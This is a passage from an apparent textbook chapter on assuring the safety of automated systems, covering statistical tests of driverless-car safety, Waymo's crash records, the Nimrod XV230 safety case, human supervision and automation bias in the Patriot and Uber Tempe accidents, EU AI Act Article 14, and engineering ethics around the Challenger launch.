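Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a car no safer than the benchmark would have at most a one in 20 chance of covering this distance without a death. It doesn't mean that a car that does so has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. The distance or number of runs needed without a failure is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. The taxi's 3,000 track runs without a collision came from the same rule, since 3 divided by a rate of one in 1,000 is 3,000.

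A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. If the benchmark is the 2024 death rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, the required distance without a death falls to 250 million miles, because it takes fewer miles to show that a vehicle beats a higher death rate.

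Showing that a car is no worse than average is also the easiest version of the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars killed 20 per cent fewer people, a fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it at the same level of confidence. They concluded that developers could not prove safety before launch by test driving alone. Testing for injuries takes less driving because injuries are much more common than deaths. On the same assumptions, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car was no worse than the benchmark of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

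### What the crash records show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. When the company was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. That estimate is now out of date because Waymo has grown rapidly since then.

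The total looks tantalisingly close to 275 million, but it doesn't pass Kalra and Paddock's test. Their calculation allows no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in which a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo waiting in traffic. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes. It compares less severe crashes instead:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
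|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The company built the benchmark from police crash reports and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out motorways. It gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy city centres have more crashes. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

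The top row is based on few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, or about three instead of 58. A true average of eight could easily produce only three by chance, but eight would still be 86 per cent below the benchmark. A more awkward problem is that Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three serious crashes among the unknown cases would double Waymo's rate, though it would still be far below the benchmark.

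Waymo assumes that human drivers don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes, though the adjustment makes their advantage larger.

The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, conducted by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, that used a tougher benchmark of recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than those newer vehicles. No comparable crash rate exists for sober, attentive drivers, since nobody records how many miles they drive.

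An independent comparison using less data produced similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers had, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'.

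IIHS's data on Waymo's driving came from the company itself, in crash reports it had to send to the federal government and mileage it had chosen to release. Other developers don't release their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries where they currently operate, but it provides little information about other developers' cars, or about Waymo's own on snowy roads, which hardly feature in the data.

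### What a software update does to the count

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. Under a strict standard, only miles driven by the current version should count. Chambers (2025) takes this position in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, arguing that changing one line of code or one neural network parameter invalidates any claim based on past operating hours. Koopman (2025) is more cautious in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of the same discussion, saying that every update "potentially" invalidates earlier experience.

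Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks, so each version covers 20 million miles. If nobody dies in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 20 million, or 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the benchmark. If only the current version's miles count, the company could operate for decades without a death and never show that its current software was as safe as an average driver.

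Waymo pools data from its software versions because splitting the data would make each comparison weaker. It notes that researchers do the same for other safety features, sometimes combining data on automatic brakes from several manufacturers. Pooling is a fair way to estimate how much good the technology has done so far. To use the total to approve next month's software, someone also has to argue that the new version is similar enough to the old ones. Most people would accept that argument for an update that changes only the voice that greets passengers, but the old miles deserve much less weight if the company has retrained the pedestrian detector.

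The pooled record does support a claim about the company's process. If dozens of releases have passed the same checks and then had few crashes, the checks are probably good at stopping bad software. A serious mistake can also show up quickly in injury counts. In a week of 5 million miles, Waymo's average rate would lead to about three injury crashes and the human rate to about 19, so a release no safer than human drivers would stand out within days, but only after people had been hurt. A flaw that killed one person every 50 million miles could easily go unnoticed until the next release or the one after.

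### Nimrod: the aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Relying on a machine's good record while the machine changes is an old mistake. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked on to a pipe that could reach 400 degrees. The crew couldn't reach the part of the fuselage where the fire started, and it had no automatic extinguisher. All 14 people aboard died.

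BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records. The work took almost four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the aircraft had changed by 2006. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that engineers had introduced design flaws in 1969, 1979 and 1989, all of which contributed to the loss. There had also been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people had come to accept. This is known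 as normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to see a warning sign as normal because earlier warnings did not end in disaster.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. The team had not properly dealt with 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230.

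Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's executive summary, which concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is convincing even allowing for hindsight, because analysts in an ordinary session should find a hazard like fuel near a very hot pipe, in a space without an extinguisher, on the first morning.

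Some engineers take Nimrod as evidence against safety cases in general. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. Haddon-Cave made many of the same complaints, but he called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted shorter ones, written by the people who operate the machine instead of by consultants.

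### Arguing the other side

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to judge that evidence leniently. A safety case is prone to this bias because its writers start with the conclusion that the taxi is safe and then look for support. Haddon-Cave called such documents self-fulfilling prophecies. He warned that large diagrams can make the problem worse, since readers may mistake the number of boxes for the strength of the argument.

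He proposed calling the document a "risk case", so that its writers would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. Tim Kelly and John McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, suggested that the main claim for an old aircraft should be that its risks are under control, with a list of the exceptions. The new wording may help a little, but a team that already believes its aircraft is safe could write a complacent risk case just as easily.

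Clymer and colleagues use "risk case" for something more demanding, a separate argument that the system is dangerous, which they recommend reviewers read alongside the developer's safety case. A second team assigned to explain how a Nimrod might catch fire would probably have started with the fuel and the hot pipes. For the driverless taxi, such a team might look for the street where people step into the road most often, or compare the test dummies with the people who live nearby.

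The second team needs the same data as the first, enough time, and managers who won't punish it for succeeding. Even then, both teams can overlook the same problem, as the two hospital teams did with missed doses. Former operators or accident investigators would make a better second team than another group of designers.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour a stricter form of safety case called Assurance 2.0, in which developers record defeaters, or doubts about the argument, and how they resolved them. Reviewers can then see which doubts the team considered and reopen one if new evidence appears. But a team can record a doubt without resolving it, and officials accepted the Nimrod safety case with many risks still open. A developer therefore also needs a rule that an unresolved defeater stops the launch unless a named person accepts the risk in writing.

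Authors can also state how confident they are in each claim. This is useful because small doubts add up. Suppose the taxi's main claim depends on ten supporting claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If ten independent claims are each 95 per cent likely to be true, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one is false, which a reader who sees "95 per cent" ten times might not realise. That chance rises to 50 per cent if the doubts never overlap, and could be as low as 5 per cent if they all have the same cause. Engineers writing a safety case therefore need to say how the claims are connected as well as how sure they are of each.

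These numbers are only as reliable as the judgement behind them. The first Therac-25 analysis gave probabilities without explaining them, which made guesses look like measurements. A developer can do better by predicting the rate of injury crashes before each release and comparing the prediction with what happens. After 20 releases, reviewers would know whether the company's confidence had usually been justified. They would have to wait far longer to check predictions about deaths, which are much rarer. It is hard to tell whether safety cases make machines safer, and *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* discusses which research methods could produce evidence on the question.

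## Human supervisors: what a person watching the machine can prevent

A safety case may rely on a person who watches the machine while it runs and steps in when it goes wrong. This safeguard is easy to promise, but how much it prevents depends on what the person has to do, how much time she has and what she can see.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The loop terms used earlier for weapons apply to any machine. A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop can only stop the machine, and a person out of the loop can do neither. The easiest way to tell the first two apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. When the sentry gun's operator falls asleep, the gun does not fire if she is in the loop, but it keeps firing if she is on the loop.

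The US Army's Patriot air defence system can work either way. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system won't fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises it, but fires in automatic mode unless an operator halts it. The Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns that defend warships also put people on the loop. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, describes how sailors switch these guns on, set limits such as target speed, and watch them in real time. A loitering munition that searches a wide area for enemy radars after launch may have nobody watching it.

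A car's safety driver is on the loop, and a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi is out of it. These terms describe who can act but not how well they do it, and even an operator in the loop prevents very little if they approve every target within a second.

### What a supervisor needs

An effective supervisor needs enough time, the right information, the authority to stop the machine, the competence to know when to do so, and no penalty for stopping it. If one of these is missing, the others may not help. Reviewers can check all five for the sentry gun:

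| Condition | How it could fail | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The gun fires two seconds after marking a target | Whether operators in trials stop it before the shot |
| Information | The operator sees only the picture that misled the classifier | Whether she has a second camera or a patrol she can call |
| Authority | She must phone a commander before pressing "stop" | Whether she can stop the gun by herself |
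| Competence | She has never seen the classifier make a mistake | Whether she has practised on its real errors |
| No penalty | Every unnecessary stop goes on her record | What happened to the last few operators who stopped it |

Someone with time and authority can still be wrong, like the remote agent who misjudged a school bus for a robotaxi.

The engineers who design the machine decide much of what is in this table before any operator arrives. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field. That is a good reason to test supervision before approval, although armies and companies can change training, staffing and software later.

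### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising a machine is hard. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. That leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can help, but someone still has to notice if it fails.

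Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without practice and the operator is needed only when something unusual has happened. She needs more skill than someone who does the job by hand every day, but has less chance to acquire it. A driver who has to take over from her car once a month gets only 12 chances to practice a year, all in emergencies. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

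After the Patriot accidents of 2003, an American general emailed Hawley's laboratory to ask how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored a set of gauges during a simulated flying task. The gauges were accurate and all the students could see them clearly. Some students also had a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed attention, which was usually right but missed some events. Students with the computer responded to only 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97 per cent of the same events.

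This comparison covers only the events that the computer missed, so it doesn't show that the students would have done better overall without the computer. It does show that a person and a machine together don't catch everything that each would catch alone. Many students also followed wrong advice that the gauges contradicted.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a security task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then saw a recommendation, attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

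People who knew least about AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge makes them careful.

Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. The participants were also barely better than guessing at the task. In practice rounds without a time limit, they averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to ignore advice. The experiment is good evidence that background affects how people use an algorithm, but weaker evidence about trained crews. A smaller result, relevant to reviewers, is that telling people the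 algorithm had been through "extensive testing" made them about two percentage points more likely to switch, even though the researchers had randomised whether its advice was right.

Training people to use AI may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received only sound advice scored about 85 per cent, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent. The trial was small and involved no real patients.

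### When the person and the machine fail together

Suppose the sentry gun's operator has to approve each shot. In tests on randomly selected pictures of harmless people, half taken in daylight and half at dusk, she recognises 90 per cent of the people in daylight as harmless and 30 per cent of those at dusk, an average of 60 per cent. An engineer might conclude that she will catch 60 of every 100 errors the classifier makes.

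That would be true if the classifier's errors were spread evenly between daylight and dusk. But dusk is difficult for cameras as well as for people. If 90 of the 100 errors happen at dusk, she catches far fewer:

| Situation | Caught in daylight | Caught at dusk | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Errors mostly at dusk | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 36 of 100 |
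| Errors mostly at dusk, and she trusts the classifier when unsure | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 18 of 100 |

In the last row, automation bias cuts her success at dusk from 30 to 10 per cent. Her eyesight and training are the same in all three rows.

The earlier example of 100 guns produced one classifier error every two days. If operators caught 60 per cent of these errors, one would get past them every five days. If they caught only 18 per cent, one would get past them about every two and a half days, which is little better than having no operators. A review board should therefore ask what share of the classifier's own mistakes the operators catch, because a test on randomly chosen pictures will usually give too high a figure. A second sensor that works in the dark, such as a thermal camera, would probably help more than a second operator looking at the same screen.

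### Patriot, 2003: trusting the automatic mode

According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Three airmen died in the engagements with the friendly aircraft.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the computer displayed a symbol on the radar screen. According to an accident summary from the UK Ministry of Defence, the symbol meant that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew made one further check, an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The lack of a reply appeared to confirm the computer's conclusion, and the crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

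The Tornado's equipment for answering such queries had failed, probably because of a power fault, although FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had seemed normal to the crew. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that two other causes were the system's overly wide criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles and rules for opening fire that did too little to protect friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal also reported that part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. Accounts of the accident therefore call the battery "autonomous", but here the word means that it was cut off from other units.

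After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the display, the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once a launcher was ready. The missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit a US Navy F-18 instead, Hawley writes, killing the pilot.

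The officer had authority and was paying attention, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode. Commanders had added a human check by changing the meaning of an ordinary order, and the changed order was easy to get wrong under pressure. Participants in an STPA session like those described earlier might have caught this problem by asking what happens if someone gives the "ready" command too early.

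Earlier decisions had made such mistakes likely. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training hadn't covered this. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills until they could do them quickly, but had little practice in judging confusing situations. The Army also often gave key positions to inexperienced people. Hawley had warned about many of these problems in a 1992 paper.

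An Army briefing in 2003 recommended operating the Patriot missile system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Manual operation would suit aircraft, which usually leave a crew some time to check, but not ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step. Patriot successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles. The problem was that one automatic mode covered most of the process and gave crews few chances to influence it.

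The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added more oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon. His evidence shows that the Army found it hard to provide adequate training even after three deaths, but it comes mainly from one system whose crews were poorly prepared, so it doesn't establish that better training would fail.

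### Uber in Tempe, 2018: one person and a silent alarm

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events:

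| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
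| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits the woman at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It then treated her as a new object with no past movement, so it couldn't predict where she was going, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

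The engineers had built in the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system checked the hazard, and the engineers relied mainly on the operator to act in an emergency. The system gave her no warning that the second had begun. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. In Tempe the alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

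The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these tests itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse, but the factory system would still have given her a much better chance.

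Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in the car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The company had given operators a simpler tablet for recording events, but the NTSB found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one and took away a safeguard.

The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down, or nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. A camera recorded her face, but managers rarely checked such recordings. Uber's self-driving unit also had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, Fortune reported. With the Volvo's automatic braking disabled, very little protected pedestrians when the operator looked away, and a safety plan would have required someone to consider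 that risk.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her less hard. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. After the crash, Uber took steps that had been possible before it. The company put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time, turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on and let its own system brake hard to soften a crash.

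### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

The officer in the second Patriot accident fits this description. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crew had followed their training and probably didn't know they had fired at an aircraft.

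In the Tempe case, prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. This case fits less neatly, because she could control whether she watched the road. Her blame doesn't reduce the company's, though. The people who chose to remove the second operator and leave the first without a timely warning had months to consider those decisions.

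The threat of punishment can't keep an operator alert for hours in front of a machine that almost never fails, and it doesn't help an officer who misunderstands what mode his weapon is in. Some people argue that operators will stop paying attention without that threat, and it may discourage them from using their phones.

### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that people usually can't do what these policies expect. The policies therefore give false reassurance and make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. The agency can then blame that person when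 something goes wrong.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show, with evidence the public can examine, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

A weak check is better than none, as long as nobody relaxes another safeguard because of it. In the earlier calculation, an operator who caught only 36 of 100 errors would still have spared 36 people. But at Uber, engineers held back the brakes, which didn't depend on the operator, partly because they expected her to act.

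Another reply is that people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. A soldier would never confuse a school bus with an ostrich, so a person might catch some absurd errors that a more accurate classifier makes. This is probably true, and engineers can measure it by showing operators the classifier's real mistakes. Green's demand for evidence is even more reasonable for an operator who has two seconds to act than for the decisions he wrote about, such as who receives a public benefit, where officials often have days to think.

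### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

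Another article requires the organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these rules cover most of the five conditions, but they cover time less fully and don't expressly protect a supervisor who stops a system that turns out to have been right. The duty on automation bias also looks weak, since the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to use AI critically and still did worse when its advice was wrong. A provider that wants to do more than the minimum could measure how many of the system's mistakes its supervisors catch.

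These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, such as the sentry gun. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval laws. But the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for automated vehicles under those laws.

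## The engineering ethic: duty to the public, dissent and refusal

Design reviews, review boards and human supervisors all depend on people willing to deliver bad news. The engineering ethic is the professional norm that engineers put public safety first, report what the evidence shows and don't approve what they believe is unsafe. Codes of ethics put this norm in writing, although most people who build machine-learned software have never had to sign one.

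### What the codes require

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association, begins its list of members' duties with the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". In a creed that NSPE adopted in June 1954, engineers already pledged to place the public welfare above all other considerations.

More specific rules follow from this duty. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, she must notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". She may approve only documents that meet the applicable engineering standards. If her employer insists on a design that doesn't meet them, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

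IEEE, the international association of electrical engineers, also calls public safety paramount and asks its members to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. ACM, the main association for computing professionals, revised its code in 2018. The code requires members to report signs that a system could cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, members may need to blow the whistle, though ACM warns that careless reports can do harm too. ACM also asks for "extraordinary care" with machine learning, and says that developers who can't reliably predict a system's future risks should reassess it frequently or not deploy it.

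### Law, loyalty and conscience

Suppose an engineer on the driverless taxi from the earlier example finds that its pedestrian detector often misses wheelchair users at dusk. Her company may still be allowed to launch, since American car makers certify their own vehicles. Her duties under the engineering ethic go further than her legal duties, but they are less strongly enforced. NSPE warns that the opinions published in its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* are not legal advice. An engineer who ignores them risks her standing in the association, whereas a state licensing board can take away her licence.

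An engineer also has a duty to her employer. Under the NSPE code she must act as a "faithful agent" and keep the company's information confidential, unless the law or the code authorises her to disclose it. So she should take a safety problem to her managers first. If they overrule her and people are in danger, her duty to the public comes first. But the code doesn't specify which outside authority she should notify or how much danger justifies doing so. She has to judge both herself, which is difficult when she may lose her job if she is wrong.

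Refusing on grounds of personal conscience also differs from objecting under the engineering ethic. A pacifist might refuse to work on the sentry gun even if it never made a mistake. Her refusal deserves respect, but a review board learns nothing about the gun from it. An objection under the engineering ethic rests on evidence and standards that other engineers can check, such as the number of wheelchair users the detector missed.

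### Does the ethic protect anyone?

The usual argument for the ethic is that engineers see hazards before other people do, their codes oblige them to speak up, and speaking up changes decisions.

Engineers are often the first to see a hazard, as the safety engineer in the Atlas missile silo was when the oxygen level rose. But nobody on the design team had noticed that a crew would have to lower a fuelled missile. With learned software, the first person to notice a weakness may well be someone outside the design team, such as a wheelchair user whom a driverless taxi nearly hit.

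The obligation to speak is limited, because the codes bind only people who accept them and may not have much influence even on those people. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 168 students and professional developers written dilemmas. Telling some of them to consider the ACM code made no significant difference to their answers. People may behave differently on a real project, but the result gives little reason to think that publishing a code is enough.

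Whether an engineer's warning changes a decision depends on who hears it. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier realised that a strong wind could bring down the Citicorp tower in New York, which he had helped design. He told the owners, and welders strengthened its joints at night over the following weeks. Robbie Miller, an operations manager at Uber, had less success. Five days before the fatal crash in Tempe, he emailed senior colleagues to warn that the company's test cars were having frequent collisions, as The Information reported in December 2018.

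Nobody knows whether engineers' warnings are more often ignored or acted on. Investigators search a company's emails after a disaster, so ignored warnings tend to become public, while warnings that lead to quiet repairs usually don't. LeMessurier's warning, which led to such a repair, became widely known only in 1995.

### The Challenger launch decision

The best-known test of the engineering ethic took place by telephone on the evening of 27 January 1986. NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, were alarmed because forecasters expected the temperature in Florida to fall to about 18°F (−8°C) overnight.

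Each booster was built in segments, with two rubber O-rings in every joint to keep hot gas from escaping. At ignition the joint opened slightly, and the rings had to spring back fast enough to keep it sealed, but cold rubber springs back slowly. When Thiokol's engineers compressed a ring and then moved the metal away from it, the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F (24°C). At 50°F (10°C) it hadn't regained contact after 10 minutes, when the test ended.

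Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, had examined the boosters from a January 1985 launch, the coldest until then. The rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and he found soot where gas had blown past them. In July 1985 he warned his managers in a memo that a failure of the joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". The engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) when Challenger launched.

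On the call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting to launch until the rings were at least 53°F. Bob Lund, their vice-president for engineering, supported them. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the booster project, pointed out that gas had also leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. He objected to a new limit on the eve of a launch and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another NASA manager, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

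Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, with a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, and gave up when the managers stopped responding. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

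When Thiokol rejoined the call, its manager Joe Kilminster said that the temperature evidence was inconclusive and that the second ring would provide a backup. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that a joint in the right booster had failed, and that the NASA officials with the final say had never heard about the engineers' objection.

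The temperature data were stronger than they seemed on the call. The managers had compared damaged flights with one another and left out the flights without damage. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, analysed all 23 earlier flights for which inspectors had records of these joints:

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
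| 65°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| Above 65°F | 3 | 16 |

Seven of the 23 flights had damaged rings. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among those seven is:

7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.004, or about 1 in 250

This comparison exaggerates the evidence a little, because the 65°F cut-off was chosen after looking at the results. It also doesn't show what would happen at 29°F, since no shuttle had flown at a temperature close to that. But that lack of experience was a good reason to wait. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts, and they did not show this comparison.

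### Bad managers or drifting rules?

For years, Boisjoly said that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please NASA, with which the company was then negotiating its next booster contract. He told the Rogers Commission that the engineers had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe. Seventeen years later, engineers worried about Columbia's wing were also expected to prove the danger.

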